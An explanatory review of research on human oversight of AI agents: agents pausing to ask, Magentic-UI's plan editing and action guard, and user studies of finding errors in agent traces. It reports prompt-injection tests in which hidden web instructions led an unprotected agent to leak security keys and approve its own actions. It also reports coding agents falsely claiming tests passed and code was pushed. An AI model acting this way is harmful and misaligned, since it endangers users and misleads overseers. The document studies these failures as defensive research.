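Peng and colleagues tested Morae's pauses on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. About 60% of its pauses were correct, and it made 70% of the pauses it should have made. OpenAI's Operator scored 59% on both measures. But because Morae stopped more readily, it did worse on tasks that needed no pause, succeeding 45% of the time compared with 56% for Operator.

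Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine shopping, calendar and document tasks using Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae was built on.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. The difference is smaller when time spent on failed tasks is included. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae and 200 with Operator. Screen reader users also have more time to save by using an agent. In the earlier interviews, a different set of tasks took about 217 seconds each with a screen reader alone and 42 with the original agent.

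The study was small, and its results can't be attributed to the pauses alone. Unlike the other agents, Morae also played sounds as it worked and confirmed each result, which participants liked too. Not everyone wanted the same number of pauses. One participant was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought others might want more frequent pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

Checks for errors should become rarer as agents improve, but even a perfectly accurate agent would still have to make choices of taste, such as picking a flavour. Pausing to ask the user about these is worth the time only if the user cares about the decision, a value that the designer of LookOut's formula could set to zero. A saved preference could make some of these pauses unnecessary if the user can see and change it.

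### Whether agents know when to ask

Pausing to ask about a missing detail or a choice works only if the agent notices the gap. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise do. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details at a time. On a set of tasks using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task but only 39% with two details missing. When it could question a simulated user, it solved 81%. The paper also found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models asked too few.

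Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They prepared 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, most of which became apparent only after the agent had started work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" did not define "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to decide whether to ask. It found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

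When the researchers gave Claude the database requests without access to the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps, so a list of questions at the start would have missed most of them.

Newer models are much better at this. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6. These results aren't strictly comparable with those in the original paper, where Opus 4.6 scored about 24% across both kinds of task, but the improvement within the leaderboard is still large. Training can also help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it became better at asking and solved more tasks. Practice on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

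Real users should expect somewhat worse results than these scores suggest, because HiL-Bench counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and its simulated human is always available and knows the answer.

An agent also has to ask early enough for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at fixed points instead. On short tasks involving software tools, agents with an unclear goal succeeded 40% of the time without clarification, 78% when the goal was clarified 10% of the way through the task, and 50% when it was clarified 30% of the way through. By 70%, clarification no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more gradually.

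The paper's results don't generally support the claim in its abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On programming tasks, clarifying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The groups were also small, and the steep decline on the tool tasks is based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask the user questions, across 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is rather late to find out what the user wanted. Claude asked in fewer sessions than GPT-5.2 but completed more of them (11% compared with 3%), although other differences between the models could explain that.

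The timing results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose participants saved the most time when a check caught an early error. An agent booking the hotel in Leeds should therefore confirm the night and which Priya the user means within its first few steps. It can't ask which of three equally good hotels the user prefers until it has found them, and it should show the final email just before sending it. Those moments depend on what the agent finds and does, so checks at fixed intervals would coincide with them only by chance.

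## Magentic-UI: editing the plan, taking over and approving risky steps

Magentic-UI is an open-source agent from Microsoft Research that can browse the web, write and run code, and work with files. Users can step in before the work starts, while it runs and just before a risky action. Its developers announced it in *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025) and published a technical report that July. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that people can get useful work out of imperfect agents if stepping in takes little effort.

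### Booking a shuttle

One of their examples is an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. The employee types the request into a panel beside a live view of the agent's browser. A lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. Otherwise it writes a plan, in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For the shuttle, the plan might be:

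1. Browser agent: find tomorrow morning's shuttles to the office.
2. Browser agent: reserve a seat on the 8:10 and report the booking number.

The plan leaves out the company's booking page and a pick-up spot, so the employee adds both. They can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe the change in the chat. Magentic-UI starts work only when they accept the plan.

The developers chose ordinary language for plans because most people can't check a plan written as a program. This limits each plan to a simple list, with no branches or parallel steps.

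Once the employee accepts, the Orchestrator repeats a short cycle:

1. It records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and what to do next.
2. If the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
3. If the step is complete, it moves to the next step, or gives its final answer if none are left.
4. It sends an instruction to the agent responsible for the step.

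If the 8:10 is full, the employee should therefore get a revised plan to approve. But the browser agent can take several actions within one step and work around problems without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues found that agents often did more in a step than its description suggested. The plans were short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks, so accepting a plan leaves most of the decisions to the agent.

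While the agent works, the browser view animates each click before it happens. An employee who doesn't like the seat the agent chose can take over by clicking on the browser, which stops the agent. They pick another seat and send a message to restart the agent. They also have to remember to tell the agent what they changed, though the interface reminds them.

The agent can also ask for help. The Orchestrator treats the user as a member of its team and has a written description of what they can do and when to call on them. According to this description, it should try the other agents first, then turn to the user if it is stuck or meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The developers chose the wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on when best to interrupt. LookOut used an explicit calculation to decide when to involve the user, whereas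 Magentic-UI relies on a few sentences of text, which are easy to change but hard to tune.

After the booking, the employee can save the plan. A model uses the record of the work, including the employee's messages, to write a more direct plan for next time. The employee can edit it, run it again or attach it to a similar request. This feature probably has the most potential to save time on routine work. If correcting a new plan takes 60 seconds and glancing at a saved one takes 10, the employee would spend about 4 minutes on plans over 20 bookings, instead of 20 minutes. But a saved plan can go out of date if the shuttle company redesigns its website.

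### The action guard

Every action an agent proposes first goes through an automated action check, which Mozannar and colleagues call the action guard. In the first stage, the developers' label for that type of action settles the easy cases:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user approves or refuses |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
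| Never irreversible | Scrolling | The action runs |

The middle label is necessary because a click might open a menu or pay for a ticket. In the second stage, a model reads the proposed action and the task history, then decides whether the action needs the user's approval. Its instructions call for approval if the action could be hard to undo, put safety or privacy at risk, or affect other people. This includes submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase, but not typing an ordinary search query. If the model is unsure, it should require approval.

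In terms of Horvitz's formula for LookOut, the guard's prompts depend on *C*, the harm from an unwanted action, and very little on *p*, the probability that the user wants it. The guard will prompt for approval of a purchase that the user explicitly requested a minute ago. It will also let the agent select the wrong pick-up spot, because users can change a selection before submitting the form. The employee's best chance to catch that mistake is the prompt before submission, if it shows the pick-up spot.

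Separately, users can list the websites that the agent may visit freely. If they do, the agent must ask before visiting any other site, giving the address and its reason.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers switched off the protections, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private security keys. They also got it to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval button protects users only if the agent can't reach it.

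These tests don't show how much of the protection came from the guard, because the researchers turned off several defences together. When a user approved a request to read a private key, for instance, the attempt failed only because the agent ran in an isolated container that didn't hold the key. Mozannar and colleagues also don't report how often the guard missed a risky action or asked about a harmless one, which a designer would want to know when deciding whether to copy it.

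### The test with simulated users

To measure what human help might add, the researchers used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Its questions have short factual answers but can require a lot of web browsing, file reading and calculation. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o. Another language model simulated the user, commenting on the plan and answering requests for help.

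The researchers tried two versions of this user. One ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents used. The other ran on GPT-4o but could see a human-written plan for answering the question.

| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% | None |
| With the stronger simulated user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With the better-informed simulated user | 51.9% | 10% |
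| People | 92% | Not applicable |

In tasks where Magentic-UI asked the user for help, it did so an average of 1.7 times with the stronger user and 1.1 times with the better-informed one. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that light human feedback can improve results for a fraction of the effort of doing the work by hand.

But the low request rates don't count all the help the agent received. The simulated user also commented on plans before work started and supplied the final answer when Magentic-UI failed to give one. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of them, while the total improvement over the agent working alone was about 35 tasks. Since the researchers don't say how many of those 29 answers were right, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better plans or timely help.

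A simulated user also can't show how involvement burdens a person, because it doesn't lose its place in other work when the agent interrupts or get approval fatigue. Each question has one right answer, so the simulated user has no preferences to express. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in without waiting for a request. That is fair if the person is watching, but someone in a meeting might miss a request that the simulated user would have answered at once.

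The scores are out of date because they come from tests run in April and May 2025, on models that developers have since replaced several times. By that July, the best system on GAIA's test questions already scored about 80%, compared with 42.5% for Magentic-UI running on o4-mini. Help with factual questions should add less as agents improve.

The timing results may stay relevant for longer. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, so an agent that is taking much longer than usual is probably worth checking.

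### Twelve people try it

Mozannar and colleagues also gave 12 people an hour with Magentic-UI. All were somewhat familiar with agents, but none had used this one. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether a family should buy annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Magentic-UI scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine participants found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. The researchers suggest that people may not need much help with web tasks, or that the format may not suit everyday use.

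Participants liked the editable plans and edited them mostly to add personal preferences. Some were frustrated when the agent ignored their changes. Several wanted the approval prompts to let them suggest an alternative as well as answer yes or no. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan they had just asked for.

Participants disagreed about how many approvals they wanted. Half thought the agent should be able to add items to a shopping basket without asking, while two preferred more prompts than necessary. Approval before payment had wide support. The guard's single instruction to ask when unsure can't suit everyone, so a separate approval setting for each type of action would probably work better.

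Participants often took over the browser because the agent was slow or wrong, which should happen less with better models. They also took over to enter private information or to look at something that had caught their interest, and those reasons will remain even as models improve. Even after taking over, two participants couldn't get past CAPTCHAs.

One participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Several others felt comfortable leaving it in the background because they expected the safeguards to alert them if they were needed. They checked its work in different ways, from reading every screenshot to glancing at the result. One decided to trust the aquarium's prices even after noticing that the agent had taken them from an unofficial site.

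The study shows that people could use the controls and saw value in them, but not that they saved time. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure productivity, which they say would take long-term trials of people working with and without the system.

Microsoft has since replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which it announced in *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026). MagenticLite runs on two small models, one to plan and delegate and the other to operate the browser. Users can still take over at any point, and actions such as logins and submissions need their approval. The project's introduction to *MagenticLite* lists steering, approval and takeover among its features but doesn't mention an editable plan. The older version remains on a separate branch of the code.

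### Whether editing a plan makes it better

The best test of plan review with real people is the experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which had 248 participants from an online research platform. Each participant used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan or had to use it as written, and whether they checked and corrected each action or let the agent carry out the plan alone.

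Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were perfect. He and colleagues rated every plan on a five-point scale before and after editing. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and counted the answer as right if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges below cover the two groups that could edit plans.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | Participants who judged the edited plan rightly |
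|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 13% to 27% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 17% to 20% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 7% to 10% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 80% to 90% |
| Book a flight | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 82% to 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 75% to 85% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so the agent always missed a transaction. Participants who split the step fixed this, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of the others. On average, editing made plans slightly worse, because people damaged good ones. In the alarm task, for example, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among participants who let the agent carry out the plan alone.

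Editing also didn't help people tell good plans from bad. They were right about whether to trust a plan about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit it. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have got the same score, and the results for individual tasks suggest that most people did roughly that. He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible. Even the wrong ones had a clear structure and covered most of the request.

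The measure of trust is rather strict about imperfect plans. The credit card plan had a flaw, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was not foolish. The currency plan is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because it failed every time nobody could edit it, yet at least 80% of the people who had to use it as written trusted it.

The trip task often failed even though its original plan was perfect. About 81% of the people who saw that plan trusted it, which the measure counts as correct. But the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and when it worked alone, it got the trip right only 6% of the time. Checking each action raised this to 23%. Across the whole experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a perfect plan ended in a wrong result.

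Editing plans also made the tasks feel more demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. People who both edited plans and checked actions took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour. These participants got 56% of results right, compared with 54% for people who did neither, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of this may not apply to current agents. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, and participants had to learn an odd rule about one action per step. They also couldn't return to the plan once the work had started, as Magentic-UI allows. Most importantly, the tasks were not their own. Nobody needed a flight to Amsterdam, so they had few preferences to add, whereas Magentic-UI's participants used the plan editor mainly to add preferences.

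### Planning and working in turns

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built an agent into a document editor for scientists and tested it with participants who brought their own work. A researcher highlights a question in their notes and the agent proposes a plan, such as finding papers, grouping them by theme and summarising the gaps. The researcher can assign any step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time, edit the results (for instance, by removing an irrelevant paper), then change the rest of the plan based on what they have learned.

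Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, but ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, the researchers edited about a third of the steps in their plans and spent 34% of the session passively inspecting results, compared with 54% with chat.

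Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that involved developing arguments or making strategic decisions. One participant often did the last step, which had to produce the new idea, saying "I don't trust the agent" with something nobody had done before.

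This is good evidence that people value being able to divide the work and revise a plan midway, though the study had few participants, all of them researchers. Feng and colleagues did not measure correctness or time saved, so it is weaker evidence that the results were better. Because the chat version had no editable plan, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of editing results along the way.

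### Taking over during the work

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the plan and relies on takeover. It is a browser extension that highlights and explains the agent's next action, which runs if the user does nothing for five seconds. The user can instead pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and let it resume. CowPilot adds those steps to the agent's history, so the user doesn't have to describe their changes as they would in Magentic-UI.

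On 27 web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone, a person succeeded 89% of the time alone, and the two together succeeded 95% of the time. When they worked together, the person took an average of 1.1 steps per task and the agent took 6.4, compared with 9.9 steps for the person alone.

These results are less impressive than they look, because three of the researchers acted as the users. They knew the system well and were motivated to pay attention. Huq and colleagues also counted steps rather than time. If the user lets every suggestion run its full five seconds, the agent's 6.4 steps take 32 seconds to supervise. Someone who spends four seconds on each manual step would take about 37 seconds with the agent and 40 without it, so they would click less but be occupied for almost as long.

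The agent also has to be good enough to be worth correcting. With a much weaker model that succeeded 4% of the time alone, the person and agent together succeeded 81% of the time, less often than the person working by hand.

In *Collaborative Gym*, the largest of these studies in terms of real work, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, planning trips, writing about related research or analysing data. The person and the agent could each send a message or edit the shared work at any time. In 86% of the trip-planning sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions, users preferred the joint result to one an agent had produced alone.

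The agent working alone saw only the initial request, so it couldn't learn more about what the person wanted. The comparison is a fair test of whether involvement makes the result fit the person's wishes better, but people may also favour work they helped to make. Satisfaction with the process was lowest for the writing task, at 3.1 out of 5. Users doing this task often had expert knowledge and firm views on how to organise the papers, and had to give the agent step-by-step instructions. Such users may therefore save the least effort by delegating.

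Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with simulated users, which helps show how far to trust Magentic-UI's simulated test. Real and simulated users led to similar kinds of failure. Communication problems were the most common, appearing in 65% of sessions with real people and 80% with simulated users. But the same agent finished only 74% of travel plans with simulated users, within a limit of 30 steps, and all of them with real people, who made sure the work got done. Simulated users seem useful for finding problems, but less reliable for predicting how often a task will succeed.

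In a further comparison, 20 travel planners and 20 data analysts tried a version in which they had to take turns with the agent. In each group, 70% preferred the version where they could act at any time. One participant liked being able to "step in anytime to guide it". These results support Magentic-UI's design, which hands over the browser as soon as the user clicks on it.

### Why a plan can fit better without deserving more trust

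To add a preference to a plan, such as a pick-up spot, users only need to know what they want. Noticing that a step will fail is harder, because they have to know how the agent will interpret it and what it will find on the website. Most users don't know this, and a list of steps gives them few clues. This would explain why people in the Magentic-UI and Cocoa studies valued editing, while those in the experiment by He and colleagues gained so little from it.

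Trust is well placed when people trust good plans more than bad ones, and making people more cautious doesn't achieve this. Participants who edited plans became less confident in them but were no better at picking out the flawed ones. A user can also fix the one problem they noticed and reasonably feel they have checked the plan, when the serious mistake is in a step they didn't understand, or hasn't happened yet.

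Plan review can still be worth the time just because it helps the plan match what the user wants. Suppose review takes 30 seconds and a mismatched plan leads to five minutes of rework. Review then saves time overall if it prevents that rework in more than one task in ten, after subtracting the tasks where the user makes a good plan worse. This is more likely for a trip or a research project, where tastes vary, than for an alarm.

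An interface could support this by highlighting the choices that depend on the user, such as the pick-up spot and departure time, instead of asking them to approve every step in the same way. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan, so people can see what their edits would do. That might have helped with the currency plan, where a single action beside a step describing two transactions would have looked wrong. It would have helped less with the trip, because the agent could not choose the wrong itinerary until it had searched for some.

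## Three studies of agent traces: whether people can find the errors

Users can't catch a mistake in a plan review if the agent hasn't made it yet, so they also need a way to find mistakes afterwards. Magentic-UI's takeover and approval controls are little help to someone who hasn't noticed a problem. To notice one, users mostly rely on the trace, which records what the agent did and the reasons and evidence it gave. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's traces and whether a different display would help. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

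### The aquarium passes

The first study seems to draw on the same sessions as the earlier 12-person test of Magentic-UI, since the tasks are identical, but here the researchers report whether the finished work was correct. One of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of the ten recipe lists and ten of the 12 answers about the aquarium.

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened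 to be watching.

Small mistakes like these can change the answer a lot because the answer is the difference between two larger sums. To use invented prices, suppose a day ticket costs $40 for each of the two adults and $30 for the five-year-old, the toddler goes free, and the passes cost $300 in total. Four visits cost $440, so the passes save $140. If Washington residents pay $10 less per ticket, the passes save them only $20. The researchers scored answers generously, accepting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else.

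The trace lists each action and the agent's reasons for it, with summaries and screenshots. Nine participants found it wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. Even careful reading didn't always reveal errors. In the one incorrect pizza order, the participant read in the trace that three items had been added to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The first part of the checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The second part listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying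 museum passes would bring no guests.

All three displays highlighted the relevant part of each screenshot, and people could still open the full trace. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task, then judged whether the answer was correct or replied that they didn't have enough information. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
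|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all answers | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Judged correctly, wrong answers only | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly, right answers only | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time to check | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Participants' estimate of the time by hand | 451 seconds | 460 seconds | 425 seconds |

The checklist did best but took more than two minutes longer. On average, people spent longer checking with it than they thought the task would take by hand, which would leave no time saved. This comparison somewhat understates the time saved, because the checking times include thinking aloud and answering the researchers' questions, and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+" minutes. But checking with the other two displays also took most of the estimated time, and people still missed about half the errors or more.

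The results don't establish that the checklist caused the better judgements, because each display came with its own three tasks and the errors may have been easier to spot in the checklist tasks. The samples were also tiny. The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The researchers also scored the sets differently, accepting "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation tasks, but to only one of the two in each of the other sets.

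Participants slightly preferred the checklist overall, but the eight who ranked the displays for checking put the original trace first because of its detail. One complained that the checklist left the context "very torn apart". People opened the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, which may explain some of the extra time.

### The combined interface

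For the third study, the researchers put the checklist and the full trace in one window. Selecting a requirement scrolled to the text and screenshot that supported it, with the relevant part highlighted, and another link opened the website. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant it had found contradictory evidence, and a yellow question mark meant it hadn't found out whether the requirement was met. The assumptions appeared below.

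Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks this time, and set a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
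| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results. The spread is the standard deviation, and a small correction offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects:

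*g* = (difference between averages ÷ standard deviation) × correction

For confidence after a missed error, the difference is 1.18 points and the combined standard deviation is about 1.34. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.88, and multiplying by the correction factor of 0.96 reduces this to about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The intervals around these effects, which give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, are very wide. The new interface might help people find errors much faster or make them slightly slower. It might improve accuracy a lot or moderately reduce it, so the study doesn't show that accuracy stays the same. Even the increase in confidence could be close to zero. The uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because those for time and confidence were calculated as if several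 judgements by one person came from different people.

The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people accepted two right answers that people rejected with the standard trace. In this sample, the new interface saved time but did not help participants catch more errors.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the standard trace, people's average confidence was 5.05 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the figures were 4.71 and 4.82. A user who double-checks whenever they feel unsure would have caught some mistakes with the standard trace, but with the new interface, people felt about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones.

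Participants could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The process often was reasonable, but the agent had carried out one of the steps incorrectly. In the recipe task, for example, the agent usually failed to scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. A box labelled "Search the appetiser recipes" would look the same whether the agent had read the whole page or half of it.

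A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because agents usually follow one even when they get the answer wrong. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of its successful runs and 80% of its failures. Seeing reasonable steps should raise the user's confidence from 70% to only about 73%. Suppose the agent also fills in a missing figure with an estimate in 2% of its successes and 40% of its failures. A user who learns only that it did so should lower their confidence from 70% to about 10%. These numbers are made up, but they show why a short note about an estimated figure can help the user judge an answer more than a long list of reasonable steps.

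Visible evidence can mislead in a similar way. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The researchers also based the green ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. One participant said a tick made the system look "100% confident". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

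A clearer layout may not solve this. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual layouts of a model's reasoning with the raw text. People judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with the visual layouts and 17 with the raw text. The questions were easy to verify, though, so the layouts had almost no room to improve accuracy.

Displayed reasoning can also lead people to underuse their own knowledge. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether fictional job candidates would be hired. Participants made their own prediction, saw an AI's recommendation, then made a final choice. They did 20 rounds with the same information as the AI, then 20 with an extra rating of each candidate's personality, which the researchers told them the AI couldn't see.

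The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI showed no reasoning, 16.2 points when it showed brief reasoning and 15.0 points when it showed more. People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew the AI was missing something important. Shortening the reasoning didn't significantly reduce this effect. The task was artificial, and seeing the reasoning helped slightly when people knew no more than the AI did. But users of agents often know more. For example, a family choosing aquarium passes knows where it lives, but may see less reason to mention this if the trace makes the agent's calculation look thorough.

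### Showing what the agent assumed or didn't find

People are much better at noticing a contradiction than a missing step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the reasoning. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people spotted a contradiction and 66% spotted an invented detail, but only 39% noticed that an important step was missing. About 16% reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of the 39% were probably guessing. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors, but did not noticeably change how much they said they trusted the system.

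Moral judgements are very different from ticket prices, and real users don't usually have a researcher asking them to look for errors. Still, the result suggests that people rarely notice what is missing, so the interface should list it for them, as the checklist does. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked seeing the assumptions and sometimes used them to find mistakes. One ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays conveyed only confidence in the result.

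A standard trace of the aquarium task might read: "Searched for ticket prices. Opened the ticket page. Opened the membership page. Calculated the cost of four visits. Compared it with the passes." Every step is sensible, and there is no sign that one of the prices was a guess. With the invented prices from earlier, a redesigned trace could begin, "Annual passes save about $140, or about $20 if you live in Washington," followed by:

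| Status | Detail | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Ticket price for a five-year-old; the agent used an estimate of $30 | Open the ticket page or enter the price |
| Assumed | The family lives outside Washington; residents pay $10 less per ticket | Switch to resident prices |
| Assumed | Adult tickets cost $40 on all four days; prices vary by date | Choose the dates |
| Found | The passes cost $300 in total | Open the page with the price highlighted |

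The searches and clicks are still in the full trace, but the user doesn't have to start there. The missing price comes first because the user can't judge how far off the estimate is, and every dollar of error changes the saving by four dollars. Residency also appears in the answer itself because it could remove most of the saving. When the user changes an assumption, the interface should recalculate the result. Several participants in the third study asked for a way to edit the assumptions, and three disagreed with the ones the agent had made.

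This redesign hasn't been tested, and it depends on a good list of assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. A real product would need a model to write it, and the models that Park and colleagues tested also found omissions much harder to detect than contradictions. A short list could therefore wrongly reassure users. Two participants in the third study recognised this problem and became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions.

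The last row of the table draws on *HANSEL*, in which Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) replaced logs with live web pages. They examined 96 agent runs and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run were needed to check the answer. Most of the rest were navigation, failed attempts or abandoned searches. Their system picks out the important pages and reopens them with the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position in place. If the agent looked for the cheapest flat in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search on the same page.

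In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and perceived effort of tasks they completed correctly. Because the comparison was limited to correct completions, it can't show whether people catch more errors. The system also found only 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so a user who checks every page it displays may still miss a necessary one.

### Whether the trace reflects what the agent did

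A well-designed display can't make up for an inaccurate account. Software records an agent's actions in a log, but the agent writes its own explanation and final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these records in 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and the final report made four claims about them. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

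A report has to leave out most actions to be worth reading, so the low figure isn't a fault in itself. The claims that had no support in the log are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done, so someone who compared the report with the plan might be falsely reassured.

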